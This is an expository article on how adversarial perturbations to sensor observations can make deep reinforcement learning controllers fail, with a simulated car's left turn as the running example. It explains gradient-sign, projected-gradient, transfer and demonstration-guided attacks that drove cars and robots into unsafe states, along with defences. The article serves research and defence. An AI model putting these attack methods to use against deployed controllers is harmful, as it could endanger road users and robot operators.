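# Adversarial vulnerability and limited interpretability of deep reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical control

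## Neural controllers and what safety-critical use demands of them

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control a machine by trial and error. The network takes in measurements and outputs an action, such as how hard a car should brake, and a training program adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Networks trained this way have beaten human champions at car racing and drone racing (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*), and a growing body of research applies the same methods to ordinary traffic. Two problems hinder the use of such controllers where a mistake can kill someone. A small, deliberately chosen change to the measurements can lead a well-trained network to output a disastrous action. Engineers also cannot readily tell from the network's weights why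 it outputs a given action.

### Once round the loop

An unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow to stop it. The driver has to pick a gap and, at a junction without lights, also deal with vehicles from the side. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a small set-up to train a simulated car to make this turn.

The *state* is the true condition of the world at one moment, including where every vehicle is, how fast it is moving, and whether someone is about to step off the kerb. The *observation* is what the controller receives, which here is 26 numbers: the car's own speed and heading, and the distance, bearing, speed and direction of travel of six neighbouring vehicles within 200 metres. State and observation can differ because a sensor is inaccurate or because the designers left something out. For example, none of the 26 numbers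 describes a pedestrian, yet *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes a left turn with a pedestrian crossing among its test scenarios. A controller with only these inputs would have to make that turn with no information about the pedestrian.

The *action* is a single number between −1 and 1 that sets the car's acceleration, up to 7.6 metres per second squared forwards or backwards. The *policy*, or controller, is the function that turns each observation into an action, and here it is a neural network. After every action the simulator computes a *reward*, which is the car's speed divided by 15 metres per second, minus 1 if there is a collision.

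Suppose the car is creeping forward at 5 metres per second and an oncoming car is 60 metres away. The sensors turn this scene into 26 numbers, the policy outputs 0.4, and the car accelerates into the junction at about 3 metres per second squared. The oncoming driver may brake in response. Each action therefore helps determine the next observation, a cycle engineers call a *closed loop*. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, since a wrong label does not change the next photograph.

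The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps (at most 30 in the left-turn experiments) and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*. Wei and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so a reward 30 steps away counts about 74 percent as much as an immediate one. The *value function* is the expected return from a given state if the car keeps following its policy. The *Q-function* is the expected return after a particular action in that state.

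### How training produces a policy

Training starts from a network with random weights, so at first the simulated car speeds up and brakes more or less at random. The training program records what follows, estimates which actions led to a higher return than expected, and shifts the weights to make those actions more likely. It repeats this over many episodes. Most driving research uses "model-free" methods, in which the program never builds an explicit model of how traffic will respond. Li and colleagues say this is because an accurate model is difficult to obtain.

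Three algorithms recur in the research on attacks and defences:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-function for each action on a short list, such as "wait" and "go", and then takes the action with the highest estimate.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly and limits how far any one update can move it, which keeps training stable.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience, which makes it economical with data, and adds a bonus for keeping the policy's actions varied.

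PPO and SAC can output a continuous quantity such as acceleration, and according to Li and colleagues they now dominate research on learned motion planning.

Controllers use neural networks because listing the best action for every state is impractical. Backgammon already has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, and driving usually has infinitely many (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*). A network can produce actions for situations that training never visited. This makes the method useful, but it also causes much of the trouble, because nobody has checked those actions.

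### What a good average leaves out

A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Wei and colleagues count a collision as a safety-critical failure. Good average performance is only part of what matters for such a system.

Some arithmetic with the left-turn reward shows why. A car that drives at full speed for all 30 steps collects a return of about 26.0. A cautious car that averages 80 percent of full speed and never crashes collects about 20.8. A reckless car that always drives at full speed but crashes halfway through one episode in twenty averages about 25.4, assuming the crash ends the episode. Because training maximises average return, it favours the reckless car over the cautious one. A designer could reverse this ranking by raising the penalty for collisions, but training would still trade crashes against speed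 at some rate.

*Worst-case performance* is how badly the controller can do over a set of conditions, including conditions chosen to make it fail. It can be much worse than the average. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the PPO controller had no collisions in normal traffic, but it collided in 82 percent of episodes when an attacker could alter each observed number by up to 0.03 on at most five steps.

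Safety-critical use also requires that someone can check the controller before relying on it. Testing alone provides limited evidence. If a controller had no collisions in 500 simulated episodes, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that its collision rate is below roughly 0.6 percent in traffic like the simulator's. A regulator or manufacturer would want stronger evidence, which older kinds of controller can often provide.

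### What an engineer can read off a classical controller

The most common classical design is the PID controller, whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. It works from the error $e$, the gap between the desired and the measured value, and computes its action $u$ as

$$u = k_p e + k_i \int e \, dt + k_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the direction the error is heading. Three numbers, $k_p$, $k_i$ and $k_d$, specify the whole controller. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) quotes a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand industrial controllers, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers used this scheme. The book also applies the scheme to a car's cruise control, with a one-line equation for how throttle and slope change the car's speed.

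With so few numbers and a model of the machine, an engineer can calculate how much model error the loop will tolerate. Åström and Murray take a simple test process under proportional control alone. As the gain rises from 1 to 2 to 5, the lasting error falls from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.17, but the response oscillates more, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. An engineer who chooses a gain of 2 therefore has a *gain margin* of four, meaning the real process can respond up to four times as strongly as the model predicts before the loop becomes unstable. The *phase margin* measures tolerance of lag. A worked example in *Stability margins* has a phase margin of about 45 degrees at 0.8 radians per second, so the loop can tolerate roughly one second of extra delay. Such margins are concrete enough to write into requirements, and SAE's *Aerospace* standard for the flight controls of piloted military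 aircraft includes a table of them.

A classical controller is not safe by default. In the 1970s control theorists knew that the linear-quadratic regulator, an optimal design, had guaranteed margins of 60 degrees in phase and a factor of two in gain. But that design needs exact measurements of the full state. When measurements are partial and noisy, the optimal controller (called LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian) first estimates the state with a Kalman filter and then acts on the estimate. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

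Doyle's proof is a counterexample with only two state variables. Let $m$ be the strength with which the machine actually responds to commands, where the design assumes $m = 1$. One condition for stability is

$$1 + (1 - m)\,df > 0$$

where $d$ grows with the random disturbance the designer assumes and $f$ grows with the penalty the designer puts on error. Rearranged, this requires $m < 1 + 1/(df)$. If $d$ and $f$ are both 100, the machine has only to respond 0.01 percent more strongly than assumed and the loop goes unstable. A second condition squeezes $m$ from below in the same way. So a controller can be exactly optimal on average and have almost no tolerance for error.

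Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, posed a version of Doyle's example as a learning task and searched for a good policy by gradient ascent on the reward. The best policy they found had a control cost about 8 percent above the optimum, and a gain increase of 1.1 percent destabilised it. The policy was linear with four parameters, so its fragility came from optimising an average under partial observation, not from neural networks. The left-turn controller's training also optimises an average under partial observation. Choosing a better algorithm would not entirely remove the difficulty. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, proved a lower bound on how far any linear controller learned from a fixed dataset must fall short of the optimum. The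 bound is high when small errors about the system greatly degrade performance and the data reveal little about the system. For this reason, some of the classic fragile examples need a great deal of data.

The two traditions differ mostly, then, in how easily a controller can be checked. Doyle could expose the flaw in an LQG controller with a page of algebra, and recommended that designers test the margins of every design. The equivalent test for a neural network is much harder. A modest network with 26 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has about 73,000 parameters, none of which has an individual meaning as $k_p$ does. The usual machine-learning scores do not guarantee stability either. *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2021) reports networks with high test accuracy that failed to stabilise the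 system they were controlling. This may change. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) presents a way to train a network with a guaranteed margin, though standard training provides no such guarantee.

### What an attacker can touch and know

Margins protect against differences between a machine and its model. An attacker poses a different problem because they choose the error. Ordinary sensor noise is random, so its effects on the 26 inputs partly cancel. If a controller adds up its 26 inputs with equal weight and every input is off by the same small amount, the typical effect on the action is about five times that of a single error when the directions are random, and 26 times when an attacker chooses them all.

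An unfamiliar situation, such as a lorry reversing through the junction, differs from both malicious errors and random noise. Nobody has chosen it, and the observation may be accurate, but it lies outside the situations covered in the controller's training. The distinction matters because a defence tuned to small malicious errors may do nothing for the lorry, and random noise added in testing will seldom produce the combination an attacker would choose.

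*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For a car at a junction, most of the research concerns three kinds of attacker access.

| Attacker's access | What the attacker changes | At the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The observation, while the true state stays the same | The oncoming car appears farther away than it is |
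| Other agents | The true state, which the sensors report correctly | Another driver moves in a way that draws the car into a crash |
| Training | The policy itself, before anyone deploys it | The car drives normally until a chosen trigger appears, then pulls out |

Apart from access, attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. In a *white-box* attack, such as Wei and colleagues', the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute its gradients, meaning how the action would shift with a slight change in each input. In a *black-box* attack the attacker has neither, and has to learn from the victim's behaviour. White-box results are relevant even though a manufacturer is unlikely to publish its weights. Demontis and colleagues count copying a model without consent as an attack in its own right, and also describe attackers who practise on a substitute model. Keeping the weights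 secret may delay an attacker, but a safety case should not rely on it.

### Why vulnerability and opacity are worse together

Engineers cannot read a neural controller the way they read a PID controller, so they cannot find and correct its excessive sensitivity to certain inputs by inspection. Instead, they have to look for weaknesses by attacking the controller, and a failed attack may only mean that the attacker did not search well enough. Wu and colleagues name the lack of transparent decision logic as a security risk because it makes behaviour under abnormal inputs hard to predict.

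Adversarial vulnerability also makes a controller harder to interpret. If a controller responded smoothly to its inputs, an engineer could examine a few hundred decisions and reasonably assume that similar situations lead to similar actions. That assumption is unsafe for a vulnerable controller. The car may wait for an oncoming vehicle, for reasons that look sensible, but pull out in front of it when the observed distance and speed shift by an amount no passenger would notice. An explanation of the first decision then does little to predict the second. Repairs are also harder to check, because an engineer who retrains the network to fix one bad response may alter most of its 73,000 parameters at once and has no list of the other responses that changed.

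## How small changes to sensor readings change a controller's actions

Wei and colleagues used the same calculus that trained the network to find the small changes to the observation that made their left-turning car crash. Training computes how a loss varies with the network's weights and adjusts them accordingly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how a loss varies with the observation, and adjusts that instead.

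### One step along the gradient

The attacker first chooses a *loss*, a number that rises as the controller's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. To make the waiting car pull out, for example, the attacker could use the acceleration the network outputs as the loss. The gradient of this loss with respect to the observation is a list of 26 slopes, one for each number in the observation. A positive slope means that raising that number raises the loss.

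The attacker then moves every number by the full *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative:

$$\tilde{o} = o + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o)\big)$$

Here $o$ is the true observation, $\tilde{o}$ is what the controller receives, and $L$ is the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the *fast gradient sign method* for image classifiers. Only the signs of the slopes matter, because each number has its own allowance and the attacker gains nothing by leaving part of it unused. The calculation needs only one backward pass through the network, so it is fast enough to repeat at every control step.

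The physical error that a budget $\epsilon$ allows depends on how the designers scaled the inputs. If 200 metres is scaled to 1, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker misreport a distance by up to 10 metres, which is not negligible at a junction. If 15 metres per second is scaled to 1, the same budget allows a speed error of up to 0.75 metres per second. Budgets from different experiments are therefore comparable only if the inputs are scaled the same way.

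### A linear controller with 26 inputs

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a controller that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 26 inputs, every weight is either 0.5 or −0.5, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Each input can then shift the action by only 0.025. An attacker who matches every change to the sign of its weight gets all 26 shifts to add up:

$$\Delta u = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{26} |w_i| = 0.05 \times 26 \times 0.5 = 0.65$$

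If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel. The average effect is zero and the standard deviation is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{26} w_i^2} = 0.05 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{26} \approx 0.13$$

In the left-turn simulation, an action of 1 means an acceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared, so the aligned perturbation changes the acceleration by about 4.9 metres per second squared and a typical random one by about 1.0. With the aligned perturbation, a car that should be braking at 2.3 metres per second squared (an action of −0.3) would instead accelerate at 2.7 (an action of 0.35). Random signs would produce the full shift in that direction about once in 67 million tries.

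Goodfellow and colleagues used essentially this calculation to explain adversarial examples in general. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They attributed this linearity partly to designers choosing components that behave linearly and so are easier to train. The effect of an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. With 26 inputs, the attacker's advantage over noise is a factor of about 5. A controller that reads four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so the factor is 168.

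A real controller differs from this linear model in two ways. Its output is limited, so a car already accelerating at 0.4 can gain only another 0.6 before it reaches full throttle. Its slopes also vary across the input space. A network built from the usual piecewise-linear units is linear only within a region of that space, and the slopes that the attacker computed no longer apply once the perturbation crosses into the next region. The one-step method is therefore exact for a linear model but only approximate for a deep network. It tends to work well when $\epsilon$ is small compared with the size of these regions. When $\epsilon$ is larger, a single step may cross several regions and do less harm than a shorter one would.

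### The first attacks on trained policies

Classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples would not obviously carry over to reinforcement learning, where each policy gathers its own training data and two policies for the same task may be quite different. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tested whether it did on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained policies with DQN (deep Q-network), TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) and A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic).

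Huang and colleagues assumed in their loss that a well-trained policy's highest-ranked action is the right one, so the attack made that action less likely. With DQN, a tiny change to the image usually does not change the chosen action, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. They therefore converted DQN's action-value estimates into probabilities to compute the perturbation, and left the policy itself unchanged.

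With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 often cut the policy's return by half or more. All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. Concentrating the same total change on a few pixels usually lowered the return even further. In Pong, the best perturbation of this kind added a fake ball below the real one.

These results established the vulnerability, but the smallest perturbations provide little evidence about physical attacks. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so converting the altered image to that format erases a change of 0.001. An attacker could make so small a change only by writing directly to the network's input.

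### More steps, and a better loss

Where one large step is unreliable, an attacker can take many small ones and recompute the slopes each time. This is *projected gradient ascent*:

$$o^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(o^k + \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_o L(o^k)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is a fraction of $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any reading that is more than $\epsilon$ from its true value back to the nearest value within that limit. Wei and colleagues used 50 steps of $\epsilon/50$. Their attacker first chose an acceleration for the victim, then searched for the perturbation that brought the network's output closest to that acceleration.

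Other losses need no target. The *maximal-action-difference* attack looks for the permitted observation that changes the action most:

$$\tilde{o} = \arg\max_{\|\hat{o} - o\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(\pi(o) - \pi(\hat{o})\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\pi(o) - \pi(\hat{o})\big)$$

Here $\pi(o)$ is the policy's average action and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the randomness in its actions, so a change in action counts for more where the policy's actions normally vary little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed this attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They noted that the difference is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so the gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to move in. To get around this, they added random noise to the search.

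A large change in action is not always harmful, so another family of losses is designed to minimise the return directly, as estimated by a Q-function. The attacker looks for an observation $\hat{o}$ that minimises $Q(o, \pi(\hat{o}))$. The Q-function takes the true observation $o$ as input because the tampered action takes effect in the real situation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a one-step version of this attack and pairs it with one that pushes the action towards a random target.

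The choice between these losses can matter more than the perturbation budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attacked PPO controllers for three simulated walking robots, with budgets of 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two. For the last column of the table, the attacker trained its own Q-function on records of the victim's behaviour and made it insensitive to tiny changes in action so that its gradients would reliably guide the attack.

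| Average return | No attack | Random noise | Largest change of action | Attacker's own Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

An attack with a better loss function reduced the Walker2d controller's return by four fifths. Tests using only noise and the maximal-action-difference attack would have suggested that the controller was robust.

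A 2026 benchmark extends the comparison to controllers with a *world model*, a learned simulation of how the world responds to actions. Such a controller compresses each camera image into an internal state, carries that state forward as a memory, and learns its policy largely from imagined sequences of events. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked four controllers of this type, all from the Dreamer family, on 20 simulated tasks such as closing a window with a robot arm or balancing a pole on a cart. They compared five losses, which respectively

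- change the policy's distribution of actions
- make the policy's choice of action more random
- lower the estimated value of the situation
- push the internal state away from its true course
- widen the gap between the state inferred from the image and the state the world model predicted.

On the ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the four controllers scored 60 to 82 percent of the maximum under random noise, averaged over a range of budgets. Under the last loss on the list, one of the two least effective, they scored 30 to 42 percent. Across all 80 pairings of controller and task, lowering the estimated value did the most damage in 32 cases and making the action more random did the most in 28. Changing the distribution of actions, which is most similar to the maximal-action-difference attack, did the most damage in only 12.

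The success of the value loss is a little surprising, because lowering a value estimate does not by itself change the controller's actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had rejected a similar loss for PPO for that reason, and in their tests it barely affected Walker2d. The loss probably works on a Dreamer controller because the controller computes its value estimate and its action from the same internal state, so a perturbation that corrupts one tends to corrupt the other. The timing of an attack also matters, because the controller's memory can preserve errors introduced early in an episode after the attack ends.

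Zhang, Tan and colleagues also tried cleaning the images before the controller received them. JPEG compression and median filtering recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker did not know about them, but less against an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with the defence in mind. In pole balancing, filtering may also blur the thin pole the controller has to track.

### Attacking a network without its weights

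All of these attacks use the victim's gradients. An attacker who can only submit observations and record the resulting actions can estimate the gradients by making small random changes to the observations and measuring their effects. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) did this with two lane-changing controllers. An attacker who cannot query the victim can train a substitute network for the same task, compute perturbations against the substitute, and apply them to the victim. This works because perturbations that fool one network often fool another, a property called *transfer*.

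Huang and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of partial knowledge. The first knew the victim policy's architecture and training algorithm but not its random starting weights. The second did not know the algorithm either. The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games even perturbations computed using a policy trained with a different algorithm significantly lowered the victim's return.

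Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied weaknesses shared by separately trained networks. Korkmaz looked for directions in image space along which a small shift greatly lowers a policy's score, while random noise of the same size has little effect. Korkmaz computed such a direction from a single frame of one episode, then added the same pattern to every frame of another episode and measured the damage on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the score from choosing the worst action every time).

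With one method of computing the pattern, the damage in six Atari games ranged from 0.52 to 1.0. Patterns computed in a different game still caused damage of between 0.31 and 0.99, while damage from random noise never exceeded 0.08. In James Bond, the fixed pattern caused damage of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for a pattern recomputed for every frame. The fixed pattern kept pushing the policy towards the same action, and the character could no longer jump far enough to clear obstacles.

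Korkmaz concludes that the policies rely on features of the games that are useful for scoring but easy to disturb, and that these features come from the training environments more than from any one network. Patterns computed from ordinary policies also damaged policies trained to resist attack, by 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. Transfer between games is less general than the main result suggests. With a second standard method of computing the pattern, transfer from another game almost disappeared in three of the six games (0.02 to 0.04). Atari games also share a screen format and a small set of actions, so a controller that reads 26 numbers about traffic might share much less with controllers for other tasks. The evidence is stronger for transfer between networks trained on the same task, which is the kind an attacker would need.

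### An attack built from 20 recordings

An attacker can get gradients from a substitute network but still needs a loss that represents danger. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, learned such a loss from recordings of safe behaviour. They attacked controllers trained with *safe reinforcement learning*, which maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker did not know the target controller's weights or how the safety cost was defined, and sent the controller no trial observations. The only information about the controller was 20 recorded episodes of normal operation.

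The attacker trains three networks:

- The *learned constraint* scores how unlike the recordings an observation is. Training pushes its output towards −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from a learner that the attacker trains alongside it.
- The *surrogate policy* is that learner in its final form. It practises the task in the attacker's own copy of the environment, earning the task reward and paying a penalty whenever the constraint score is high.
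- The *dynamics model* predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. It learns from the recordings alone.

At each control step the attacker chains the three together and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises

$$\hat{c}\Big(f\big(o_t, \, \pi_s(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big)$$

where $\pi_s$ is the surrogate, $f$ the dynamics model and $\hat{c}$ the learned constraint. At the left turn, the surrogate would turn a candidate perturbation into an acceleration, the dynamics model would predict where that acceleration leaves the car, and the constraint would score how far this departs from recorded safe driving. The dynamics model receives the true observation $o_t$, since altering a sensor reading does not move the car. After 25 steps of projected gradient ascent, the attacker passes the altered observation to the real controller.

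Fan and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated tasks, with three attack budgets for each. In four tasks, a car or drone had to circle within a boundary or move down a corridor below a speed limit. The fifth task used a map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In 12 of the 15 conditions, the attack caused more safety cost than random noise, the only baseline that had as little access to the controller. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the controller's reward and cost estimates.

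At the largest budget, the car in the corridor went from almost no unsafe steps per episode to 257 out of a possible 300. The effect in MetaDrive was much milder, with the cost rising from 0.01 to about 12 in episodes of up to 1,001 steps. That cost counted only driving faster than 10 kilometres per hour, and collisions were recorded separately. The return on that map barely changed, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have missed the violations.

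In the other three conditions, random noise did more harm than the attack. For the drone in the corridor at a budget of 0.10, noise caused about 129 unsafe steps per episode and the attack about 66. That controller was fragile enough to fail without a deliberate search for harmful changes. The attack's advantage over noise was also smaller across a wider set of controllers. When Fan and colleagues attacked more independently trained controllers using each one's own recordings, the attack did more harm than noise in 19 of 33 conditions. With recordings from a different controller for the same task, it did so in 25 of 33. The attacker therefore needs recordings of a safe controller for the task, but not necessarily of the one under attack.

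The robot test is more convincing. A small wheeled robot drove around an indoor track using 130 input numbers: 128 from a network that compresses the camera image, plus its measured speed and turning rate. With changes to these inputs limited to a size of 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random noise of the same size did so in none of 5 runs, and the robot stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack. Two simpler attacks, which used the same surrogate but only tried to change the action, succeeded in a combined 10 of 25 runs. So the learned constraint seems to add a good deal to what the surrogate's gradients provide.

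Fan and colleagues also attacked controllers that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations, again with a budget of 0.10. The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Each figure comes from one trained controller.

| Training of the victim | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under attacks that raise reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
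| Under attacks that raise safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| With a penalty for changing its action under perturbation (best of three versions) | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Training under attack helped the circling car somewhat but left the corridor drone worse off. Penalising changes of action worked far better, but on the corridor task it reduced return without any attack from 1,137 to 553. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings before releasing them was an unreliable defence. It weakened the attack on the circling drone in 14 of 15 conditions but made the recordings much less useful for legitimate training, and on the corridor drone it sometimes made the attack many times stronger. Driving more slowly also protected cars in the corridor. The slower cars had no unsafe steps at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker had access to their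 gradients.

### Getting between the sensor and the controller

An attacker can prepare this attack with twenty recordings, but carrying it out requires reading the current observation at every control step, running the search, and replacing the observation before the controller receives it. Fan and colleagues describe this as a compromised perception pipeline. On the robot, they altered the 130 numbers after the camera image had been compressed and did not try to attack the camera itself. Zhang, Azad and colleagues assume an even more capable attacker, who can change every sensor value at once by up to 10 percent for any length of time. They do not explain how the attacker gained access to the vehicle.

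An attacker with that much control might be able to send throttle commands directly, and would then not need adversarial perturbations. The attack makes most sense when access is partial. For example, malicious code in a supplier's perception software might be able to change the reported distance of an oncoming car but not control the brakes. Small changes may also get past checks that would catch an implausible reading or an impossible command.

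Checking sensor readings for consistency could make these attacks harder. The perturbation budget limits how far each reading may move, but does not require the altered readings to agree with one another or with the previous ones. If an oncoming car's reported distance jumps by several metres while its reported speed stays the same, a simple tracking filter could flag the mismatch. An attacker who knew about the filter would have to search the smaller set of perturbations that obey the laws of motion.

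Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker outside the vehicle might mislead a lane-following policy by painting the road, but paint cannot change from one control step to the next, and it affects only part of the image. Korkmaz's fixed patterns do not need to be recomputed at every step, but they cover the whole image, and Korkmaz added them digitally.

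## How wrong actions add up over time

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong, but an attack on a controller can continue to cause harm after the first wrong action, because that action changes the true state from which every later action starts. Suppose an attacker tampers with one observation at the left turn, and the car pulls out when it should have waited. At the next control step the sensors may be accurate again, but the car is already in the junction, and stopping there may be as dangerous as carrying on.

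Other wrong actions barely reduce the agent's reward. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) therefore judged attacks by how much they reduce that reward.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

The damage from a wrong action depends on how the closed loop responds to the resulting error. As a simple model, suppose each step multiplies the car's position error by a constant $k$. If $k$ is 0.9, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to about 4 millimetres in 30 steps. If $k$ is 1.1, it grows to 1.7 metres. If an attacker adds another 10 centimetres at every step, the error after 30 steps is about 1 metre in the first case and 16 metres in the second.

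Control theorists call a target state *stable* if trajectories that start near it stay near it, and *asymptotically stable* if they also converge to it. They usually prove stability with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that decreases along every trajectory. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) reviews this method. Ordinary reinforcement learning only maximises return, so the resulting control loop may or may not be stable.

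### A decision process with an attacker in it

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor $\gamma$, and the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

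In the 2020 paper that introduced the maximal-action-difference attack, Zhang and colleagues added an attacker to this model to form a *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. For each true state $s$, there is a set $B(s)$ of states that the attacker may show the controller instead, such as all those within the perturbation budget. The attacker picks a state $\hat{s}$ from this set, and the controller chooses its action as if $\hat{s}$ were true, but the next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. The model assumes that the controller would observe the full state if there were no attack. This is simpler than the left turn, where the 26 numbers omit part of the state.

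For a fixed policy $\pi$, the expected return under the worst possible attacker satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\big]$$

The policy's probabilities depend on the false state $\hat{s}$, while the transitions and rewards depend on the true state $s$. Because $\tilde{V}(s')$ appears on the right-hand side, the attacker weighs the immediate loss of reward against how bad the next state will be. It may allow a good action now if that leads the victim to a worse state later.

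To solve the equation, one can start from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 460 rounds reduce it a hundredfold. This method converges to the exact worst case, but it only works for problems with few enough states to list.

### Three states and no best policy

Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to show how much an attacker changes the problem. In each state, the controller can stay or move to the next state in a cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can show the controller any state in place of the true one, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

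Without an attacker, the best policy is to move out of state 1 and then stay put, which earns 1 at every step and a return of 100. An attacker can reduce the return to zero by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The controller then chooses the wrong action in every state. A controller that chooses between moving and staying with equal probability at each step still earns 50 under this attack, because it ignores what the attacker shows it.

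| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary best policy, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary best policy, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move, worst attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always stay, worst attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Stay half the time, worst attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay nine times in ten, worst attack | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

No policy in this example is best from every starting state. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a controller must always stay when it observes either of them. It must also always stay when it observes state 1, since otherwise the attacker would show it state 1 and get it to move. But a controller that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where choosing its action by coin toss would earn 50. An ordinary Markov decision process, without an attacker, always has a policy that is best from every starting state,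 and that policy need not be random. When an attacker can change what the controller observes, a designer has to decide which starting states matter most and accept worse results from others.

One objection is that the example gives the attacker far too much power. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) argues that in practice the true state and the perturbed observation usually have the same optimal action, so the ordinary optimal policy is already robust. This seems right for most moments of a drive. When the nearest car is far away, a 10-metre error in its distance does not change the right action. But the argument fails where the right action switches from "wait" to "go", and an attacker will look for those moments. A trained network also only approximates the optimal policy, so it may change its action where the optimal policy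 would not.

Even a far weaker attacker can defeat an optimal policy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, computed the best policy for a small grid with a target and several traps, using a table of values instead of a neural network. The attacker could misreport the position by only one square, yet it made the policy run into a trap repeatedly. The weakness was in the policy itself, so a smoother network would not have helped.

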